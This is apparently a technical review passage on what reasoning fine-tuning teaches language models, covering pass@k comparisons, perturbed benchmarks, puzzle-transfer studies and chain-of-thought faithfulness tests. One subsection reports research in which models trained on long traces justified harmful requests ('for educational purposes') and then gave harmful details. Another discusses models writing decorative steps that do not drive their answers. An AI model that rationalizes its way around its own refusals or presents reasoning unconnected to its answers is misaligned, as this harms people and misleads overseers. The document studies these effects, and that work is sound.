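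Even if training releases an ability the model already had, the content of the training solutions matters as well as their layout. When training used 500 of the LIMO problems, the best-organized and most carefully checked solutions gave about 15 points more on AIME than the poorest. In form-only controls on the same starting model, most of the gain also disappeared when the steps no longer followed from one another.

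### How short a program is enough

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure superficiality by how much information must be added to a pretrained model to make it good at a task. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. The program can use the model's weights, which don't count toward its length. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to a pretrained model makes a short program sufficient for many difficult tasks.

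Such a program can contain a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of added weights. The researchers compress the text of training examples using the model. Tokens to which the model assigns high probability take few bits, so the compressed size in bits is roughly the total SFT loss divided by ln 2.

If 800 traces of 5,000 tokens each have an average loss of 0.5 nats per token, each token takes 0.5/ln 2 ≈ 0.72 bits to encode on average, and the whole set fits into about 360 kilobytes. Traces in a familiar style take less space because the model predicts them better.

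On GSM8K, the pretrained models started between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 545-byte program brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte one brought it to 78.4%, so nearly everything else needed to reach those scores must have come from the pretrained model. The same methods never brought a 7B model with random weights above 1.1%.

SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, needed a larger program, about 6.2 gigabytes, to reach its best GSM8K score. Models that their developers had already post-trained needed almost no program, but that post-training had included GSM8K examples.

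These sizes are upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. The definition also sets no program length below which a change counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead report the whole trade-off between program length and score, which at least lets supporters and critics of the hypothesis argue about the same numbers.

Program length ignores computation, which is a more serious limitation for the question of new ability. A short program could train the model for months before it answers any questions. The laboratory's 800 questions and answers would fit into a small file, and the researchers don't count standard software libraries toward program length, so a program that runs RL on those questions would be short however much the model learned during training. A short program therefore shows that a task needs little added information, but not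 that the base model would have solved it in 64 or even 64,000 attempts.

### The laboratory's 64 attempts

The chemistry laboratory now samples both its models 64 times on each of the 400 test questions. On a single attempt, the base model scored 46% and the tuned model 58%. With 64 attempts, the base model reaches 84% and the tuned model 82%. Because both models answered the same questions, the standard error of the two-point difference is about 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance and the base model has effectively caught up. Guessing probably doesn't explain much of the base model's improvement, because the questions ask for numbers and formulas with many possible values.

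Equal totals can still hide an exchange of one set of questions for another, so the laboratory also compares the models question by question:

| | Tuned model solves it | Tuned model never solves it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model solves it | 310 | 26 |
| Base model never solves it | 18 | 46 |

Even if the tuned model got those 18 questions right on every attempt, they would add only 4.5 points to its single-attempt score. So at least 7.5 of the 12 points gained must come from questions the base model could already solve some of the time.

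Only the 18 questions could show a new ability in this test, and some of them are probably there by chance. If the base model solves a question 1% of the time, it has about an even chance of missing it in all 64 attempts. The laboratory can sample the base model another 64 times per question and count how many questions switch between solved and unsolved without any training. It can then give the base model a few hundred more attempts at the 18, and have a chemist read the tuned model's solutions to any the base model still hasn't solved. A sound solution that uses a method from the training traces would be reasonable evidence that the model learned some chemistry.

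The laboratory may only need training to release an ability the model already had. A chemist who asks a new question has no answer key, so 64 attempts that include one right answer are of little use, and they cost 64 times as much to generate as a single attempt. A model that is right on the first attempt 58% of the time is a better tool than one that is right 46% of the time.

The choice is less clear when a program can check each attempt, as with code that has to pass tests, because the base model may do just as well if the developer can pay for many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that repeated attempts help most on problems that a model rarely solves, which are the ones it tends to stop solving after RL. The 26 questions that only the base model solved are worth re-examining for the same reason.

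If the base model does as well on the 800 training questions as on the test, it can write its own correct traces for about 670 of them, so the laboratory should need to pay a stronger teacher or a human expert for only the other 130 or so.

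## Whether the gain survives changed problems and new domains

So far, the chemistry laboratory has tested its models on the same 400 questions. The tuned model's lead may depend on features those questions share with the training set, such as typical values or the way one chemist phrases a problem. To find out, the laboratory can change the questions gradually and see how much of the lead remains.

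Suppose one question asks for the pH of hydrochloric acid. This acid releases all its hydrogen ions in water, so the pH is simply minus the base-10 logarithm of the concentration. The changes form a ladder, with the smallest at the top of the table:

| Change | Question | Answer | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | What is the pH of 0.010 mol/L hydrochloric acid? | 2.0 | – |
| New numbers | What is the pH of 0.0050 mol/L hydrochloric acid? | 2.3 | Remembered answers, or weak arithmetic |
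| New wording | A flask holds hydrochloric acid at 0.010 mol/L. How acidic is it on the pH scale? | 2.0 | A method that depends on familiar phrases |
| More steps | You dilute 10 mL of the 0.010 mol/L acid to 100 mL. What is the pH now? | 3.0 | Errors that build up, or a fixed number of copied steps |
| A different method | What is the pH of 0.010 mol/L acetic acid? | 3.4 | A learned method applied where it does not fit |
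| Another domain | A physics or programming problem | – | A gain limited to chemistry |

The acetic acid question differs from the original by one word, but the solver has to work out an equilibrium because acetic acid releases only a small share of its hydrogen ions. A model that answers 2.0 has used the original question's method without accounting for this.

A drop means little by itself, because the changed questions may be harder for any model. The base model's drop on the same questions shows how much harder they are. With *S* for a score on the original questions and *S*′ for a score on the changed ones, the extra drop from training is

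$$D = (S_{\text{tuned}} - S'_{\text{tuned}}) - (S_{\text{base}} - S'_{\text{base}})$$

*D* is the gain on the original questions minus the gain on the changed ones. If *D* is near zero, the gain has survived the changes. The tuned model should come from a late checkpoint, because scores can dip early in training and recover last on problems outside the training domain.

### New numbers and new wording

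Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) popularized this kind of test with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each one 50 times to make 50 versions of the test. They tested 25 models, all long superseded. Changing the numbers lowered most scores, while changing the names had less effect. Twenty-one models scored higher on the original problems than they did on average on the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into training data.

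The researchers also took the spread between versions as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce it. Gemma-2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) provides a clearer case of a gain that did not survive new numbers. Huang, Guo and colleagues rewrote 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, mostly by changing numbers, so that the original method still worked. MetaMath-13B, an older model fine-tuned for mathematics, solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their rewritten versions. On problems from MATH's test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the rewritten versions. It had apparently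 learned the solutions to particular training problems but little that helped with others.

Some much newer models also depend on particular values. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tests whether models can predict the result of running a short program. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored about 99% on the original inputs. With changed inputs, GPT-5.2's score fell to about 80%, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall.

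The new numbers in a changed problem should be about as large as the old ones, or the test will measure arithmetic as well as method. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose their number ranges with this in mind. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites a test that changed the numbers by increasing amounts, in which accuracy fell by up to 52%.

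Rewording tends to lower strong models' scores less. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports average losses of 0.4% to 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks, depending on the kind of change. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) made much larger changes, scrambling the text of AIME problems, for example by reversing every word, and telling the models how to undo it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept most of their accuracy, but average losses among open-weight models reached 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, but those refusals aren't evidence about its mathematical ability. Unscrambling uses tokens, and the researchers counted any response cut off at 32,000 tokens as wrong, so the limit may explain some of the open models' losses.

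A developer can also sort individual questions by whether the model still answers them correctly after they are rewritten. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) starts from problems that a model always solves and rewrites each in seven ways. It calls the model's success robust if accuracy never falls by more than 10 points, and spurious if any rewrite lowers it by 25 points or more. Because one bad result out of seven is enough for the "spurious" label, a model can easily earn it by chance. With eight attempts per rewrite, a model that is right 95% of the time will miss at least two of the eight in about 6% of cases. Over seven rewrites, it has about a one-in-three chance of being labeled "spurious". The base model needs to be tested in the same way before a developer can attribute spurious successes to fine-tuning.

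### More steps or a different method

Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened their problems. In one, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the total is $24. If there is also a 25% discount on bills over $10, the total is $18.

Accuracy fell with each added clause, and the second clause lowered it more than the first. The researchers saw this as support for their view that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But some drop is unavoidable because each added step is another chance to make a mistake, and a discount on the whole bill may be harder to handle than another price band.

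Their test with irrelevant details is better evidence of copied methods. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted them and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by over 65% on problems like this.

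MATH-Perturb goes further by making small edits to problems so that the original solution method fails. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three sit together is 1/12. In the changed version, the three give talks in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes simplified the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

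All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on these problems. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Original problems | Changed, same method | Changed, different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

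Huang and colleagues conclude that the models are biased toward familiar patterns of reasoning. The scores alone can't establish that, because the changed problems were designed to require harder skills, and a model with sound reasoning but less mathematical knowledge would also do worse on them.

It is also hard to say which model is the most fragile. Llama lost 27 points and o1-mini lost 16, but their ratios of right to wrong answers fell by nearly the same factor, 5.2 for Llama and 4.5 for o1-mini. When a base model and a tuned model start from very different scores, a developer should compare their drops both in points and in this ratio.

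The errors are more informative. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to a remembered method or condition. A quicker check is to count wrong answers that match the answer to the original problem. These made up less than 10% of errors for most models, so a model with a low count may still be misapplying old methods.

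Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This fixed many errors but introduced many new ones, and most models gained less than five points overall. They suspect that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would mislead a model in much the same way. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable worry for anyone with only a few hundred similar traces.

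Newer models handle these changes much better. On the 115 problems from MATH's test set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 53.9% when the old method still worked and 23.5% when it did not. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reports 94.0% and 84.0% for Qwen3-8B on the same two sets. All six models in that comparison still did worse on the harder set, and *RIDE* (2025) reports that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 also lost accuracy on competition problems rewritten to be harder. The unchanged MATH problems no longer separate the best models. According to Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), the top score had reached 96.4% by January 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

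### The "mirage" experiments

Nobody outside a model's developer can be sure which problems were in its pretraining data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training models from scratch on letter puzzles. Operation F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. A typical puzzle gives four letters and two operations, and the trace contains the result of the first. For HUSP with F1 and then F2, the trace gives UHFC and the answer is HFCU.

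The models solved every puzzle of the kinds they had trained on, but usually failed after a change in task, length or format:

- **Task:** After training on three of the four possible pairs of operations, a model almost never solved the fourth. With F2 twice as the missing pair, 0.01% of answers were right, although the first step always was. In another run, a model that had trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, then applied F2 out of habit.
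- **Length:** Models trained on four letters solved no puzzles with three or five. Those trained only on two-step puzzles failed with one or three steps.
- **Format:** Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced more tokens in the question.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning in written steps is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they kept that conclusion when the study appeared in the *Findings* of the 2026 ACL conference.

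They also prove a bound on how badly a model can do on new questions. Let *R* be the average loss, *B* the largest possible loss, and *n* the number of training examples. Let Δ be the total variation distance between training and test questions, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le R_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

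This is only an upper limit, so it allows the loss to grow as the questions become less familiar but doesn't prove that it must. Once Δ reaches 1/2, the middle term alone equals *B*, so the bound rules nothing out. Δ is 1 in the length test because four-letter and five-letter puzzles never overlap. The argument for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

Some of those experiments were unfair. In two of the task tests, F2 never appeared in training, so the model could not have learned its meaning. Some format changes deleted an operation, which changed the puzzle itself. The failures on new combinations of familiar operations, and on new lengths, are more meaningful.

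Goedecke argues in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to be informative about large ones. He also argues that the puzzles call for computation rather than reasoning, because there is only one path to follow and never a reason to write "wait" and try another. He adds that people also reason badly outside their own fields, so a claim that models don't really reason needs a human comparison.

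In a later version of the study, Zhao and colleagues partly answered the objection about size by training models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and fine-tuning two pretrained models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. Both pretrained models solved all the familiar puzzles, but on new combinations of operations Llama solved only 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. Both failed almost completely on puzzles with one or three steps.

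However, each of these models trained for 24,000 updates on 128 examples at a time, or about three million puzzles of nearly the same kind. The experiment shows that a large model can learn a very narrow skill from very narrow data. It gives little evidence about a model trained on varied problems, and the puzzles still have only one path. Adding examples of the new kind, about 0.015% of the data, quickly fixed most failures. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch, but it helps a developer who can find a few examples of each kind of problem.

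### What a model can learn from a number game

Ren and colleagues tested transfer between domains with more realistic data. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on four sets of about 20,000 examples. The first set had long traces of Qwen3-32B solving mathematics problems. The second had only the final solutions from those traces, and the third had human-written solutions to the same problems. The fourth had long traces for Countdown, a game of combining a few numbers to reach a target. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

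| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 77.8% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Long mathematics traces | 66.0% | 95.1% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Same solutions, no exploration | 17.0% | 82.4% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 74.8% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Long Countdown traces | 41.7% | 91.5% | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

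Removing the exploration lowered the AIME score by 49 points, even though the questions and final solutions stayed the same. The exploration may have helped because it gave the student more text to learn from and taught it to write longer responses, which leave more room to calculate.

Training on human solutions gave the worst results on every test. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the solutions, since many skip steps. An unfamiliar style could also have contributed, because the other three sets came from a model in the student's own family.

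The Countdown result is the most surprising. To make 24 from 4, 7 and 8, a solver might try 4 × 7 − 8, get 20, reject it, and then find (7 − 4) × 8. Training on the game teaches no geometry, probability or number theory, so new mathematical knowledge can't explain a 27-point gain on AIME. But in its traces, as in a good contest solution, the solver tries something, compares the result with the goal, and goes back if it fails. The gains on science and programming questions also fit this explanation, although the IFEval score fell slightly.

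Searching and checking were probably not new to Qwen3-14B-Base. It may have learned to do both during pretraining, and training on Countdown may only have led it to do so regularly. Ren and colleagues did not train a form-only control, such as a copy of the model trained on Countdown traces with their steps shuffled, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from sound searching and how much from writing more.

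Countdown helped a weaker model much less. InternLM2.5-20B went from 1.7% to 2.3% on AIME, or two more correct answers in 300 attempts, and from 53.7% to 54.5% on MATH500. Ren and colleagues suggest that general procedures need enough existing knowledge to work with. Trying and checking methods is little help on a geometry problem if none of them could solve it. Training on long mathematics traces, which also show methods, raised the same model's AIME score to 16.7%. Countdown did raise its score on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, from 34.3% to 47.5%, so some of the training carried over.

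*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes another case of transfer from puzzles to mathematics, a subject the puzzles didn't cover. SFT on puzzle traces gave the student roughly its teacher's mix of steps, except that backtracking made up 11.3% of the student's steps and 3.2% of the teacher's. RL on harder puzzles then roughly doubled the number of linked steps in the model's solutions to difficult olympiad problems, though more steps don't guarantee more correct answers.

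Developers with few real traces may therefore benefit from adding checked traces from a puzzle that a program can grade, at least if the base model already knows the subject. Ren and colleagues used 20,000 of these traces, so their result doesn't show that 800 would work as well.

### When persistence carries over to harmful requests

The same training made models more likely to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave three base models the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, a safety test, before and after training, and had GPT-4.1 judge the responses. Training on long mathematics traces substantially increased the share of harmful responses from all three. Training on the same solutions without exploration increased it much less, so the mathematics itself is unlikely to be the cause.

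Before training, the models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterward, they tended to start with a warning, justify the request with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then give harmful details. Ren and colleagues searched for a list of such phrases and found them in 6.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses before training, 67.3% after training on long traces, and 31.0% after training without the exploration.

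These percentages are rough because a response counted if its reasoning contained at least three phrases from the list, which included legal and ethical caveats. Long responses had more chances to qualify, and some refusals may have qualified too. Self-justification and harmful responses rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.98, but a correlation over a few checkpoints doesn't show that one caused the other.

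Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals. If so, this is the same persistence that helped on AIME. A developer should test the model on harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, even if the training traces contain only harmless mathematics. The chemistry laboratory has more reason than most to do this, since some dangerous requests are chemistry questions.

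### The laboratory's changed questions

The laboratory now rewrites each of its 400 test questions with new numbers and new wording, without changing the method. A chemist checks the new answers.

| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 46% | 44% | 2 points |
| Tuned | 58% | 47% | 11 points |

The base model's small drop suggests that the new questions are barely harder. The tuned model dropped 9 points more, which cut its lead from 12 points to 3. With a standard error of about 3.5 points, the remaining lead could easily be due to chance.

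The extra drop needs its own standard error, because it combines four scores. If all four were independent, it would be about 5 points, and an extra drop of 9 points would be suggestive but not conclusive. Comparing the models question by question is more precise. Suppose the tuned model's advantage shrank by one on 100 questions, grew by one on 64 and stayed the same on the other 236. The total is still 36 questions, or 9 points, and the standard error is

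$$\frac{\sqrt{100 + 64 - 36^2/400}}{400} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. The 95% range for the extra drop is then about 3 to 15 points, so at least part of the original gain probably depended on the old numbers or wording.

Leaked answers are still an unlikely explanation, but the same chemists wrote the training and test questions, so the model may have learned to respond to their usual phrases and values. The form-only control recovered 9 of the original 12 points, probably by writing out its working and finishing its responses. If the tuned model does these things only when a question looks familiar, new wording could remove most of the gain, much as a single opening word switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

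The laboratory can test this without more training. It can count complete traces on the changed questions, run the form-only control on them, and then change only the numbers or only the wording. If the wording is the cause, it can rephrase the 800 training questions in several ways and train again. If the numbers are the cause, it should look for traces that rely on convenient values and compare the tuned model's arithmetic with the base model's.

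## Whether the written steps affect the answer

A score can't show whether a model's answers depend on the steps it writes. The model might get an answer straight from the question and write plausible steps to go with it. To test this, researchers change some of the written steps and see whether the answer changes too.

In the example trace about the class of students, one step gives 12 students with brown eyes, and a later step gives 18 students in the class. The table shows five ways to change this trace before asking the model for the answer.

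| Change | What the model sees | Sign that the steps matter | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | A trace that ends after "12 students" | The answer is no longer 18 | If it stays 18, the last step may be easy to do without writing it |
| Insert an error | "14 students" instead of 12 | The answer becomes 21 | If it stays 18, the model may have repaired the error |
| Paraphrase it | The same calculation in other words | The answer stays 18 | It would also stay 18 if the model ignored the trace |
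| Replace it with filler | A row of dots | The answer is no longer 18 | Unfamiliar text may confuse the model |
| Swap it | The trace of a problem about phone bills | The answer is wrong, or fits the phone problem | If it stays 18, the model may have started again |

Inserting an error into a written step is especially informative because a model that uses the step should give a particular wrong answer. The result also depends on whether the model can keep writing, since a model that has to answer immediately has little chance to correct the mistake. If it can continue, a right answer may mean that it ignored the false step or that it found and fixed it, and only the second shows any skill at checking. The next few sentences the model writes often show which it did.

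Easy questions are a problem for most of these tests because a model that can answer without a trace will probably give the same answer when the trace is cut or replaced. Researchers therefore need to know how often the model gives the same answer without a trace.

### The first tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They altered its written reasoning by cutting it short, adding errors, paraphrasing it or replacing it with dots. The model was not a reasoning model in today's sense, and its written reasoning averaged only four sentences.

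The model depended on its steps far more for some questions than for others. On algebra word problems, having the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of elementary science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Without a trace, the model scored 96% on the easiest science set and 28% on the algebra, so it needed written steps much less in science. A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answers more often than the larger one on seven of the eight sets, probably because it needed the steps more.

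A step can also affect the answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, the traces often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on a sentence-completion test they lowered accuracy by almost five points.

Lanham and colleagues found that paraphrasing the traces made little difference to accuracy, and that replacing them with dots gave no benefit over having no trace. They concluded that neither the exact wording nor the extra computation allowed by a longer output explained the gains from reasoning. Later experiments complicate both conclusions.

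### What training does to the link

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied similar tests before and after fine-tuning. They trained separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three datasets: medical questions, everyday reasoning, and GSM8K. They then cut traces off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.

After training on medical questions or everyday reasoning, Llama generally gave the same answer more often when its reasoning was cut short, so its later steps seemed to matter less. The two GPT models changed little. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller weight changes to learn a new task.

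In one example, the fine-tuned Llama had to diagnose a painful eye. Its steps kept repeating that the patient had pain or blurry vision and that this was "a serious condition that needs to be addressed immediately", so cutting a trace like this removes nothing useful.

But this is weak evidence about fine-tuning on reasoning traces, because only the GSM8K examples contained reasoning. The others contained only answers, and training on answers alone can make even a reasoning model stop writing complete traces. Llama's answers depended more on its written steps after training on GSM8K than after training on medical or everyday questions.

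A later study did include models trained on long traces. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, replaced written steps with random ones and measured the effect on accuracy. They found that SFT on a teacher's traces did not strengthen the link between steps and answers and sometimes weakened it, while RL strengthened it.

Their results also show that the written steps matter more on harder problems, since GPT-4 needed them for multiplication but not for addition. With random steps, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% on addition.

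A stronger link between the written steps and the answer may not always be better. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long trace and then a shorter worked solution. When the researchers left the trace intact but put random steps in the worked solution, R1's accuracy on addition fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. Fu and colleagues treat a strong effect of this kind as a feature of good reasoning. Yet R1 followed the random steps even though it also had a sound trace. A model that detected the bad steps and ignored them would have scored worse on this measure.

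They also tried the reverse, putting random text in R1's long trace and leaving the worked solution intact. Accuracy hardly changed. This doesn't show that the long trace is useless, because the worked solution already contained the results R1 had reached in the trace.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, got a less favorable result for RL. They cut each trace after every token and measured how likely the model was to give its eventual answer at that point. If *p*ₖ is that probability after *k* of the trace's *T* tokens, their score for the importance of the trace is

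$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k,\, p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The score is close to zero when a model's answer is fixed before it writes the steps.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RL on 40 kinds of puzzle. The score fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. On puzzles where the score ended low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so RL had taught the model to solve them without needing the trace. The score rose reliably only on puzzles where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points.

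Task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement over RL. Many of the puzzles could be solved without written reasoning, while the other study included tasks such as multiplication that GPT-4 could not do without it. The models also differed. One study started from a small instruction-tuned model, and the other included R1. The training method seems to matter more than model size. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 open-weight models in which scores for faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted the scores better than parameter count did.

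Yu and colleagues found that SFT on a small set of good traces before RL made the steps matter much more to the answer, and that their importance kept growing during RL. This is their most useful finding for a developer with few traces. Adding a reward for steps that affect the answer also made the steps matter more, and it needed no expert traces and did not reduce accuracy.

### When the model can repair the damage

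A reasoning model usually recovers from a disruption to its written reasoning if it can keep writing afterward. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They changed each reasoning trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and let the model finish it eight times.

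Two of the seven changes were meant to be harmless: a correct step from another model and a paraphrase of everything so far. Two others added noise, one with random characters and one with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and the start of a trace on an unrelated topic. The researchers counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight attempts were right.

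Most models were robust to nearly every change to their written steps, although early changes did more harm and the smallest model, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, recovered least often. When its steps included an invented fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation. So the models often corrected the errors instead of ignoring them.

Recovery was easier because the researchers kept only problems that every model had solved. A strong model may also recover by solving the problem again. QwQ-32B was robust on 97% of problems when it continued disrupted traces from the 1.5B student. The student was robust on only 67% when it continued QwQ's traces, barely more than when it continued its own.

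Paraphrasing did the most consistent harm, although it was supposed to preserve the reasoning. Normally, about 15% of the models' sentences expressed doubt about what they had just written. The paraphrases removed most of that doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Most models also stopped sooner and made more mistakes.

This differs from what Lanham and colleagues found with an older chat model. Reasoning models may have learned to check their work after words such as "wait", much as Qwen3-8B starts reasoning after "Okay". von Recum and colleagues tested this by adding "Wait" after each disruption in the logic problems. It helped most after an unrelated trace placed 10% of the way through, raising the share of problems with robust recovery by 20.5 points. For most other disruptions, the gain was at most about three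 points. Copied form can therefore be useful, at least in a model that has learned how to continue after the cue.

Copying a teacher may not teach that second part well. In a separate test, models had to find the first mistake in someone else's reasoning. DeepSeek's 32B student found it in 31% of logical deductions and 31% of word-sorting problems, while QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, found it in 67% and 53%. Both found it in about 90% of multistep arithmetic problems.

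Recovery also takes extra text, which a developer who looks only at accuracy would miss. After a wrong step, the median model wrote 16% more than in its original trace, not counting the inserted text. After the Wikipedia paragraph, the median model wrote 158% more, and the 1.5B student wrote 665% more. Medians are safer here than the paper's averages because one model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote at least four times as much after every kind of change, including the harmless ones.

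### Steps that make no difference

Tests of single steps suggest that many of them have little effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The score for a step *s* is the average size of the two effects:

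$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\big)$$

The second measurement is for steps that repeat earlier work. Suppose a trace calculates 12 and later checks it correctly. Changing the check may not affect the answer while the original calculation is still there, but the check could correct the answer if the original calculation were wrong.

The researchers call a step decorative if changing it moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On competition problems from MATH, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones.

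The model may still have needed the decorative steps to reach its answer. An abandoned attempt has no effect on the answer once the trace contains a better approach, but it may have helped the model find that approach. Many of these problems are also easy for current models, which would lower the scores overall.

Training gives better evidence that some of the text is unnecessary, because a small set of shortened traces can teach a model to write less without lowering its accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. On MATH, its responses shrank from 732 tokens to 488 and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper reports a 66% reduction in length, but these figures give 33%. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 76% to 87%.

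### Most of the gain comes before the first answer

Models seldom change an answer when they recheck it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find each point in a reasoning trace where an answer appeared, and counted everything after the first answer as reflection. People who checked a sample judged 94% of the extractions correct.

Across eight reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

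The researchers then tested whether reflection is useful in training data. They took traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them after the first statement, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each training set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered about half as many questions as the one with the shortest. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

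Averaged over the two models, scores were 4.05 points higher after training on traces cut at the sixth answer than after training on traces cut at the first. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later reflection for only 0.3. Both kinds of training led the models to write about as much before their first answer, so longer calculation doesn't explain the gain. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model learns from rechecking because it includes several ways to solve the same problem. Results didn't clearly differ between training traces that contained corrected mistakes and those that contained only confirmations.

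RL followed the same pattern. It improved first answers by 7.7 points for a 7B model and 4.6 points for a 32B model, while the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

These figures understate the overall value of checking, because a correction made before the first full answer counts toward that answer. Checks after that answer can matter too. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first answer reduced token use by 30%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%, and accuracy on AIME 2025 by almost six points. Some of that loss may have occurred because the small model used to detect answers stopped Qwen too soon.

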